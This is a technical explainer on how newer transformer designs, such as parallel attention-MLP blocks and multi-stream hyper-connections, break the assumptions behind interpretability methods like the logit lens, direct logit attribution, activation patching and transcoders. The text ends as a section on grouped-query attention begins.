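# Architectural features that break the assumptions of interpretability tools

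## What interpretability tools assume about a model

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To explain a prediction, researchers record the intermediate values behind it, change some of them, and trace the output back to particular parts of the network. They developed many of these methods on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and on small models of the same design. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still introduces the field through that design.

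Newer models depart from GPT-2's design. Some run two parts of a layer side by side, share weights between attention heads, or rotate vectors to encode position. Others replace attention with a running memory, take in images, or use a mixture-of-experts design, which chooses among many sub-networks for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls this design the dominant choice for scaling language models. On any of these newer models, a method written for GPT-2 may stop with an error message, or it may return a number that no longer means what it meant in GPT-2. To tell which will happen, one has to know what the method assumes.

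### The residual stream

GPT-2 looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version). It adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The result then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of replacing the vector.

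Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^{0}$ for the starting vector. Layer $l$ takes two steps, in order:

$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The MLP reads $m_i^{l}$, a vector that already includes the same layer's attention update. Attention at position $i$ reads only positions up to $i$, because the model has to predict each token without access to later ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the sublayers affect one another only through what they add to it.

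Substituting each step into the next turns the final vector into a plain sum over all $L$ layers:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The final vector is the embedding plus every write. A later sublayer can erase an earlier write only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do so. To make its prediction, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each item in the vocabulary. This gives each item a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Herbst and colleagues credit the final vector's additive structure with making attribution methods possible.

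It also lets researchers compare layers that are far apart. They can multiply the output weights of one sublayer by the input weights of a later one to see how strongly the later one reads what the earlier one wrote, regardless of the layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

### Attention heads

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives the same answer. The sum above therefore splits further, into a separate term for each head. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus 144 head outputs and 12 MLP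 outputs, leaving aside constant bias terms.

Each head has four weight matrices. Applied to a stream vector $x$, they give a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$, and $W_O$ carries the head's result back to the full width of the stream. The score with which position $i$ attends to position $j$ is the product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of the head's width $d_h$ (64 in GPT-2):

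$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

On the right-hand side the query and key have disappeared. What remains is a function of two stream vectors with a single fixed matrix, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, in the middle: the head's QK form. A softmax over all $j \le i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then writes

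$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

to the stream. The matrix $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV map. It fixes what the head writes when it attends to a position, and the QK form fixes where it attends, so an analyst can study the two separately and, in part, from the weights alone.

Elhage and colleagues used this split to explain induction heads, which they found in two-layer models. When a token occurs for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence and raises that token's score as the next prediction. The attention pattern shows where the head attends, but not how it finds that position. A head in the layer below has already copied information about each token's predecessor into the stream, and the induction head uses that copy to compute its keys.

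### Normalisation, and why tools fold it away

The formulas above leave out one operation. Before each sublayer, and again before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the stream vector:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and so is multiplying by $\gamma$. A linear step always follows, so one can merge the learned parts into it. With $n$ for the centred and rescaled vector and $W$, $b$ for the next weights and bias,

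$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,n + (W\beta + b)$$

Interpretability tools commonly do this folding when they load a model. The model still computes the same function, but an analyst can now multiply a weight matrix by a direction in the stream without separately accounting for how $\gamma$ scales each coordinate.

Folding cannot remove $\sigma$, which differs from one vector to the next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole operation as linear apart from a constant shift, provided $\sigma$ is treated as a constant. Elhage and colleagues note a drawback of this simplification, which is that two routes through the model that pass through different layers also pass through different scale factors, so their sizes are hard to compare. Many later models, including Llama 2,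 use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

### Reading the stream

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and $W_U$ to the stream vector after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional prediction. In GPT-2, these predictions tend to start as nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers and move towards the final answer, which often appears well before the final layer. The lens works only if the middle layers use the same directions for the same tokens as the final layer does. The residual equation makes this likely, because each layer starts from the vector it received, but does not guarantee it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also cautions that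 even where the lens appears to work, layers may represent the same feature differently, which makes the output hard to interpret. Its remedy, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer.

Direct logit attribution takes the final sum apart instead of cutting it short. Since $W_U$ is linear, the logit of a token is the sum of what each write contributes to it. Only the final normalisation stands in the way, because $\sigma$ depends on all the writes together. The analyst therefore computes $\sigma$ once, from the complete final vector, and holds it there. After folding, the contribution of a write $c$ to token $t$ is

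$$\frac{u_t \cdot (c - \mu(c))}{\sigma(x^{L})}$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token. Herbst and colleagues describe the step as a linearisation around the final residual state. The method needs a complete list of writes, all made to one stream, each reaching the unembedding by addition alone.

As an example of the arithmetic, suppose the stream holds two numbers and the next word is either "Paris" or "Rome". The embedding supplies (1, 2), an attention block adds (4, −2), and an MLP adds (2, 1), so the final vector is (7, 1). The example uses RMSNorm because centring would flatten a two-number vector onto a line. The RMSNorm scale here is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. The row of $W_U$ for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (0, 1).

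| Write | Vector | To "Paris" | To "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Attention | (4, −2) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The sums match the model's real logits exactly. The attention block accounts for the entire margin in favour of "Paris", and the other two writes cancel. But the table does not predict what would happen without one of the writes, because it holds the scale constant. Removing the MLP's (2, 1) changes the final vector to (5, 0), which lowers the scale to about 3.54 and raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.41, even though the MLP's attribution was positive.

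Constant terms can also affect comparisons between outputs. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* mentions a GPT-2 example in which the model has to choose between the names Mary and John. The bias left over from folding raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, when the total difference between the two logits is 3. Nanda cancels this bias by averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped.

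### Changing the stream

The other classic methods intervene while the model is running. Libraries such as TransformerLens make this possible through hooks, which are named points in the forward pass (the computation from input to output) where a researcher can read or overwrite intermediate values, called activations.

Ablation removes a component's output and lets the model recompute everything after it. In the two-number example, deleting the attention write from the final sum leaves (3, 3), with no margin. If attention were ablated in a real run, the MLP would read a different vector and might write something else. If it wrote (0, 1), the final vector would be (1, 3) and "Rome" would lead by 0.89. Ablation thus captures indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out. It requires components that can be switched off separately and a replacement value that the rest of the network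 can process as ordinary input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component's average output slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They also warn of backup heads, which become active when an ablation disables the head that normally does the job. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the ablated head seemed far less important than it was.

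Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another prompt. To find where a model stores the location of a landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. A second run, on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one of them, say the output of one MLP, with the saved value. The researcher records how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the run for every other component. Because the prompts differ in one respect only, the result concerns the landmark and leaves out whatever both prompts share, such as the language. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component $n$ as

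$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the behaviour, and "do" marks the overwriting. One can also patch the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can disagree. If a behaviour requires two components together, restoring one of them achieves nothing, while corrupting either destroys it. If one of the two is enough, restoring either brings the behaviour back, while corrupting one changes nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of the technique in the literature and little agreement on how to choose between them.

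All variants of activation patching need the component to exist in both runs, at matching positions and with the same place in the computation. A refinement called path patching also relies on each sublayer's input being a sum of earlier components' outputs. This makes it easy to replace what one component sends to another without changing what the first component sends to any others.

Patching costs one forward pass per component, and Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \cdot 10^{9}$ neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces the repeated runs with a gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as each activation changes:

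$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this estimate for all components at once. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation roughly 30,000-fold when covering every head and position of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) extends the estimate to every connection between components. The formula assumes that the output changes almost linearly with each activation over the size of the patch. Nanda found this to be a decent approximation for small pieces such as head outputs, but a bad one for a whole residual stream.

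### Splitting activations into features

Heads and neurons are often poor units of explanation. Models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on recorded activations to find better units. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

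where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both the error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ and the total size of $z$, so that only a few entries of $z$ are active at a time. Each entry is a feature, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. An SAE belongs to one point in the model. It needs a steady supply of activations from that point, and it needs a direction to keep its meaning from one token to the next. Herbst and colleagues describe SAEs as standard but expensive, with several known limitations.

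An SAE learns to reproduce its input, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as $\lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\hat{x}$ is the transcoder's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity term. Transcoders are much wider than the MLPs they imitate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each and attaches them after the normalisation that precedes the MLP.

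The gain lies in tracing one feature to another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) motivates it with a feature for Polish surnames that patching, on one input, shows to be important for activating a feature after the MLP. Patching cannot tell whether the same link holds on other inputs. With transcoders, the influence of feature $i$ in one layer on feature $j$ in a later one is

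$$z_i(x)\;\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big)$$

The first factor is the activation of feature $i$ on this input. The second is the dot product of the direction that feature $i$ writes and the direction that feature $j$ reads, which is the same for every input. The product makes sense only if the first MLP's output stays in the residual stream, unrotated, until the second MLP reads it, and each MLP is one fixed function that a transcoder can learn.

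Attribution graphs trace the calculation through a whole prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model that uses cross-layer transcoders in place of the MLPs. For a given prompt, the method holds the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run, which makes all influence between features linear. The project description of the circuit-tracer software, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the graph's contents as active features, input tokens, output logits, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended there. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

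### Visible failures and silent errors

When a model violates one of these requirements, the error may be immediately obvious. The code may crash because the new model has no hook under the expected name or because two matrices have incompatible shapes. Or the code may run but produce absurd output, as when the logit lens returns implausible tokens for GPT-Neo. Silent errors are more dangerous because the code runs and returns a reasonable-looking number that does not measure what the analyst thinks it does.

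Elhage and colleagues published a correction for a programming mistake. They had used the size (the Frobenius norm) of a product of four weight matrices to measure how strongly the heads in a two-layer model build on one another. To save time, their library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which preserves some properties of the product but changes its norm. The resulting diagram looked right because it showed the connection between previous-token and induction heads that the theory predicted, but it missed another head that two of the induction heads also relied on. A change of architecture can likewise produce a plausible but wrong result, even when the code contains no mistake.

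Attribution patching produces silent errors even on ordinary transformers. Kramár and colleagues trace one kind to attention weights close to 0 or 1. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradient and the estimated effect are close to zero, even though a real patch would shift the attention. Another kind occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects almost cancel. If they are 1.00 and −0.90, the true effect is 0.10, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% shrinks the estimate to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce the first error by recomputing the softmax and the second by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

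Running real patches on the highest-scoring components shows which ones the estimate overrated, but not which ones it missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the effects that the estimate could have missed. Direct logit attribution is simpler to check because the contributions must add up to the logit, though this check only detects missing writes, not writes credited to the wrong component.

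### The assumptions

GPT-2 satisfies all six of the following conditions. Each of the newer architectures breaks at least one.

1. There is one residual stream, and the sublayers write to it in sequence, so that each MLP reads what the attention block of its own layer has just added. Direct logit attribution, path patching and feature-to-feature tracing rely on the single stream. The order of writes determines which indirect effects are possible. Parallel attention and MLP blocks change the order, and some models keep several streams.

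2. A layer has as many key and value heads as query heads. Every head then has a QK form and an OV map of its own, and an analyst who alters a key or a value alters one head. Under grouped-query attention, several query heads share keys and values.

3. Each head has one fixed QK form, whatever the distance between the two positions. GPT-2 can meet this condition because it puts position into the starting vector. Rotary position embeddings put it into the attention score instead.

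4. The model applies the same weights to every token. A transcoder can therefore imitate an MLP as a single function, and a patched activation comes from the same component in both runs. Mixture-of-experts models select different weights for different tokens.

5. Tokens exchange information only through attention patterns. Once an analyst has recorded the patterns, they account for every route from one position to another, and holding them fixed makes those routes linear. State-space layers pass information along in a recurrent state and have no such patterns, and hybrid models combine both kinds of layer.

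6. Every input is a vocabulary item that enters at the bottom of the stack. A researcher can exchange one word for another to build a matched pair of prompts, and each input node in an attribution graph has a readable name. Image encoders supply vectors that correspond to no word, and some designs feed them in at higher layers.

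## Parallel attention and MLP blocks, and models with several residual streams

Many later models update the residual stream differently from GPT-2. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP read the same vector, and neither uses the other's output. Hyper-connections, a newer design, keep attention and the MLP in sequence but replace the single residual stream with several.

### The parallel block

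Write $r$ for the stream vector that enters a layer at some position and $r'$ for the vector that leaves it. Leaving out normalisation, GPT-2 computes

$$m = r + \mathrm{Attn}(r), \qquad r' = m + \mathrm{MLP}(m)$$

whereas a parallel block computes

$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(r) + \mathrm{MLP}(r)$$

In both cases attention also reads the stream at earlier positions. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* lists the families with the parallel layout as GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon.

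With parallel blocks, the final residual stream vector is still the starting vector plus every attention and MLP output. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) writes out this sum for parallel blocks, and it has the same form as in GPT-2. Direct logit attribution therefore works unchanged.

The midpoint $m$, however, no longer exists. No part of the model takes $r + \mathrm{Attn}(r)$ as input, although an analyst can still compute it, apply the logit lens and get a list of plausible tokens. The sum $r + \mathrm{MLP}(r)$ could equally be called the state halfway through the layer.

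A head also cannot affect the MLP in its own layer. In the earlier two-number example, which follows GPT-2's layout, ablating attention could change what the MLP wrote. In a parallel block, the MLP reads the embedding, (1, 2), with or without attention and always writes (2, 1), so ablating attention gives (3, 3). Heads in the last layer of a parallel model therefore have no indirect effects. Setting one to zero removes exactly the write that direct logit attribution measures, and the two methods' results differ only because the final normalisation scale changes.

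The change is greatest for the first MLP. GPT-J and Pythia combine parallel blocks with rotary position embeddings, which encode position inside the attention score. TransformerLens' code listing *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that the starting vector in such models is the token embedding alone. The first MLP's output at each position therefore depends only on the token there, not on its position or context, and one could compute it once for each vocabulary item and store the results in a table. If two prompts have the same token at some position, the first MLP's output there is identical in both, so patching it from one prompt to the other has exactly zero effect, whether or not the model needs that MLP.

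### Connections that disappear

Path patching and circuit searches treat a model as a graph. The nodes are the starting vector, the heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge joins two nodes when the first one's output forms part of the second one's input. A circuit search scores the edges and keeps those that matter for some behaviour. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, counting one edge per pair of nodes, the two layouts give these graphs:

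| | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Edges from heads to the MLP of their own layer | 144 | 0 |
| All edges into MLPs | 1,014 | 870 |
| All edges | 11,611 | 11,467 |
| Most sublayers on a single route | 24 | 12 |

The parallel layout removes only 1.2% of all edges, but it removes 14% of the edges into MLPs and cuts the first MLP's inputs from 13 to one. The number of complete routes through the model falls much further, by a factor of about 1,700 over 12 layers. At each layer of the sequential model, a route can skip the layer, pass through one of the 12 heads, pass through the MLP, or pass through a head and then the MLP, which makes 26 options. The parallel model lacks the 12 head-then-MLP options, which leaves 14. Any mechanism in which an MLP processes a head's output needs at least two layers in a parallel model, so the layer numbers of circuits are not directly comparable across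 layouts.

Suppose a circuit search runs on a parallel model but its edge list still includes the 144 missing edges. To test one of them by path patching, the code takes the MLP's input, subtracts the head's output on the original prompt, adds the head's output on the other prompt and reruns the MLP. In a parallel block, the MLP's input never contained the head's output. The arithmetic works anyway, and the MLP returns a different result. Attribution patching for edges has the same problem. It scores the edge from head $h$ to an MLP with input $u$ as

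$$\big(h(x^{\text{noise}}) - h(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

Both factors exist in a parallel model, and their product need not be zero. The search can therefore return, without raising an error, a circuit with connections that the model does not have. An analyst can catch this by patching the head in an ordinary run and checking that the output of the same layer's MLP does not change at all.

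### The missing midpoint in TransformerLens

On ordinary models, TransformerLens exposes the midpoint as `hook_resid_mid` and connects it to the input of the normalisation step before the MLP. It omits the hook for parallel blocks, on the grounds that they have no distinct post-attention state. The library's older model class, HookedTransformer, also omits the hook for these blocks.

Leaving out the midpoint hook should make a silent error visible. The function that collects stream vectors for the logit lens, `accumulated_resid`, has one option to include midpoints and another to add the input of the current layer's MLP. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), both options look up the midpoint without checking whether the model is parallel, so on GPT-J either one should stop with a missing-key error. The default settings skip the midpoints and work for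 both layouts. To get the MLP's input in a parallel model, an analyst has to request `hook_resid_pre`, the vector that enters the layer. A script that rebuilds the midpoint by adding the attention output to that vector will not trigger the missing-key error.

### Experiments on parallel models

Several well-known causal studies used parallel models without treating the layout as a variable. Meng and colleagues, for example, studied where GPT-J, a parallel model with 6 billion parameters, recalls facts. Meng and some of the same co-authors had earlier done this for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and used the result to develop ROME, a method that edits one fact at a time. For GPT-J, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on 501 true statements that the model completes correctly. They first added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (such as "Michael Jordan"),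 which made the right answer less likely. They then restored one internal state to its noise-free value and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. For attention and MLP outputs, they restored ten layers at a time.

In GPT-J, as in GPT-2 XL, the important sites included MLPs at the last token of the subject and attention blocks at the last token of the prompt. But the earliest attention layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect in GPT-J, which was not seen in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that these layers recognise names that span several tokens and join their parts together.

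To test whether attention at the last subject token also helps recall the fact, they again restored single states there but froze the attention outputs at their noisy values, so the restored state could not act through them. The effects hardly changed. When they froze the MLP outputs instead, the effects up to about layer 8 shrank considerably. They concluded that attention at that token is not decisive for recall and chose the MLPs of layers 3 to 8 for editing. After they wrote 10,000 false facts into those layers, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases. Edits to late MLPs or to attention blocks worked considerably worse, which supports the choice of layers.

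The parallel layout could help explain the early attention effect. In GPT-J, the first MLP receives only the token "Jordan", so only attention can begin combining it with "Michael" in the first layer, and the second layer's MLP is the first that can use the result. In GPT-2 XL, the first layer's MLP can already use the output of that layer's attention. Meng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two models also differ in size, training data and position encoding.

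*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traced how models answer questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". The study ran models on pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers, patched the output of each attention block and each MLP from one run into the other, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the other answer. In GPT-J, the largest effects came from the first MLP at the number tokens, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. The first MLP's effect is expected, because in a parallel model with rotary embeddings, patching that MLP amounts to swapping the token for that one sublayer.

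They then calculated the share of all MLP effects, on a logarithmic scale, that came from the second half of the layers at the last token. As a control, they used questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, for which a component that carries the answer should have little effect.

| Model | Layout | Share of late MLPs, answers differ | Share of late MLPs, same answer |
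|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Parallel | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Parallel | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | Sequential | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | Sequential | 33.5% | 7.4% |

Stolfo and colleagues describe all their models with the parallel equations, but LLaMA runs attention first and the MLP second. They therefore compared the two layouts by accident, and found the same pattern in both. The slightly lower shares for LLaMA and Goat are not evidence of a layout effect, because the task also differed. LLaMA's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so Stolfo and colleagues restricted those two models to single-digit answers.

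In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) tested 18 models from four families, including the sequential GPT-2 and the parallel Pythia, on tasks that require finding an item in a text. One prompt might contain a story and ask for the city, while another contains a different story and asks for the main character. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second. At early layers, this changed nothing. At late layers, the model gave the first prompt's answer. At middle layers, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the probability of this mixed answer was at least 70% of the normal probability of a correct answer. In both sequential and parallel models, the middle layers seem to hold the question in a form that later layers can apply to any story.

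None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the parallel layout, which would require two models with the same size, data and position encoding that differ only in the layer update. The agreement between layouts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments mostly patched whole sublayer outputs or the stream between layers, which exist in both designs. The layouts differ in how attention and the MLP interact within a layer, which patching the stream between layers cannot show. Variengien and Winsor used path patching to examine single heads in Pythia-2.8b and found, for example, a head that retrieves the city only when it is Cusco. But they measured the heads' direct effects on the output, and both layouts have those direct paths.

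### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections give each token position $n$ stream vectors instead of one. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, where $l$ now counts sublayers instead of layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, write the update as

$$X_{l+1} = H_l^{\text{res}} X_l + (H_l^{\text{post}})^{\top}\, F_l\big(H_l^{\text{pre}} X_l\big)$$

Here $F_l$ is an ordinary attention block or MLP that maps one vector to one vector. The read map $H_l^{\text{pre}}$ holds $n$ weights and combines the streams into that one input. The write map $H_l^{\text{post}}$ also holds $n$ weights, which set how much of the output goes to each stream. The residual mixer $H_l^{\text{res}}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that mixes the old streams. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the formula reduces to GPT-2's update. The model computes the three maps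 separately for each token, partly from the streams.

The mixers of successive layers multiply together, so in a deep stack they can amplify a signal out of control. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by requiring every mixer to have no negative entries and to have each row and each column sum to one. Any product of such matrices has the same properties, so it cannot increase the overall size of the stream state.

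Attribution becomes more complicated because a write no longer stays where a sublayer put it. Suppose a sublayer writes a vector $v$ to the first of two streams, and each later mixer keeps 90% of a stream in place and moves 10% to the other. After one mixer, the streams hold $0.9v$ and $0.1v$, and after two, $0.82v$ and $0.18v$. In general, with $F_l$ now short for the output of sublayer $l$, the final state after $L$ sublayers is

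$$X_L = \Pi_{L:0}\,X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \Pi_{L:l+1}\,(H_l^{\text{post}})^{\top} F_l$$

where $\Pi_{L:k}$ is the product of all mixers from sublayer $k$ to the last. Direct logit attribution can still split the output into contributions if the analyst records every map during the run and holds it fixed. The columns of an mHC mixer sum to one, so mixing never changes the total across the streams, which remains $v$ in the example. If a model added its streams together before the unembedding, the mixers would drop out of the calculation, leaving each write multiplied by the sum of its write weights. If it merged them with unequal weights, every mixer would matter.

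Zhao and colleagues measured how DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams. This mHC model has 43 layers, 284 billion parameters and expert routing in its MLPs. They recorded the maps at all 86 sublayers on 512 passages of web text. They measured how widely each sublayer spreads its weights as $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of the weight on stream $j$. This is 1 if a single stream has all the weight and 4 if all have equal shares. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

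The streams that sublayers read from most heavily change with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 did at 36 of the 42 sublayers in layers 22 to 42. At 38% of sublayers, the stream with the largest read weight was not the one with the largest write weight. The streams start out identical but hold different content from layer 1 onwards, where the cosine similarity between two streams averages 0.40 (1 means the same direction).

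Zhao and colleagues then simplified the maps without retraining and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse:

| Change | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | |
| Identity mixers (no exchange) in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% |
| Identity mixers in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% |
| Each mixer in layers 0–21 fixed at its average over tokens | 11.18 | 0.2% |
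| Only the three largest read weights kept | 11.42 | 2.4% |
| Only the two largest read weights kept | 12.51 | 12.1% |

Two streams are not enough, even though the effective count is two. Keeping only the two largest write weights was worse still, raising perplexity by 14% and cutting the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 95.75% to 58.15%. The early mixers matter but do much the same for every token, and the late ones do little. An analyst might therefore simplify the analysis by treating the early mixers as constants and ignoring the late ones, although Zhao and colleagues tested these two simplifications only separately.

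Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov that found a different pattern in smaller hyper-connection models, with 120 and 360 million parameters. In these models, reading, writing and interpretable features all concentrated in one dominant stream. An analyst could study only that stream and miss little, but this approach would fail on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where every stream dominates somewhere. Scale may not explain the difference, since the smaller models also lacked the mHC constraint and were trained differently.

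### Choosing a stream to read or change

To apply the logit lens to a model with four streams, an analyst has to choose how to combine them into one vector. The natural choice is the merge the model uses before its unembedding. The analyst also has to decide whether to apply the mixers of the skipped layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, applying them should make little difference in the second half of the stack, where the mixers are close to the identity, but it could change the result in the first half.

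Code written for one stream may stop with a shape error when it receives four. Averaging the streams removes the error but creates a vector that the model may never use. If four vectors have equal length and pairwise cosine similarities of 0.40, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.74 to each of them. A sparse autoencoder trained on such averages would learn features of the mixture rather than of any single stream. One could instead train it on a single stream, on all four concatenated, or on the combined vector $H_l^{\text{pre}} X_l$ that a sublayer takes as input.

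In a model with several residual streams, a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual activations to change the model's behaviour, needs a weight for each stream as well as a layer and a strength. Adding $v$ to stream $j$ changes the next sublayer's input by $v$ times the read weight of stream $j$, which may be close to zero. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a vector added to stream 0 in an early layer may reach nearby sublayers but have little influence on the late ones, which mostly read streams 2 and 3. Researchers can avoid choosing a stream by adding the vector directly to a sublayer's input, but the vector then acts on that sublayer alone and does not persist in the streams.

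Activation patching requires the same decision. Replacing all four streams at a position corresponds to patching GPT-2's residual stream, while replacing one leaves the other three with information from the original prompt. Either change can alter the read, write and mixing weights that the model computes from the streams, so part of the measured effect may come from later sublayers reading different streams. Holding these weights at their original values would separate the two effects. The problem is smaller in designs with simpler mixing. Zhao and colleagues mention Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams but fixes the mixers at the identity, so each stream is again a sum of what the sublayers wrote to it.

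## Grouped-query attention: heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, each head computes its own queries, as in GPT-2, but several heads share keys and values. Methods that treat heads as separate units are still valid for some operations on these models but fail for others.

### Why models share keys and values

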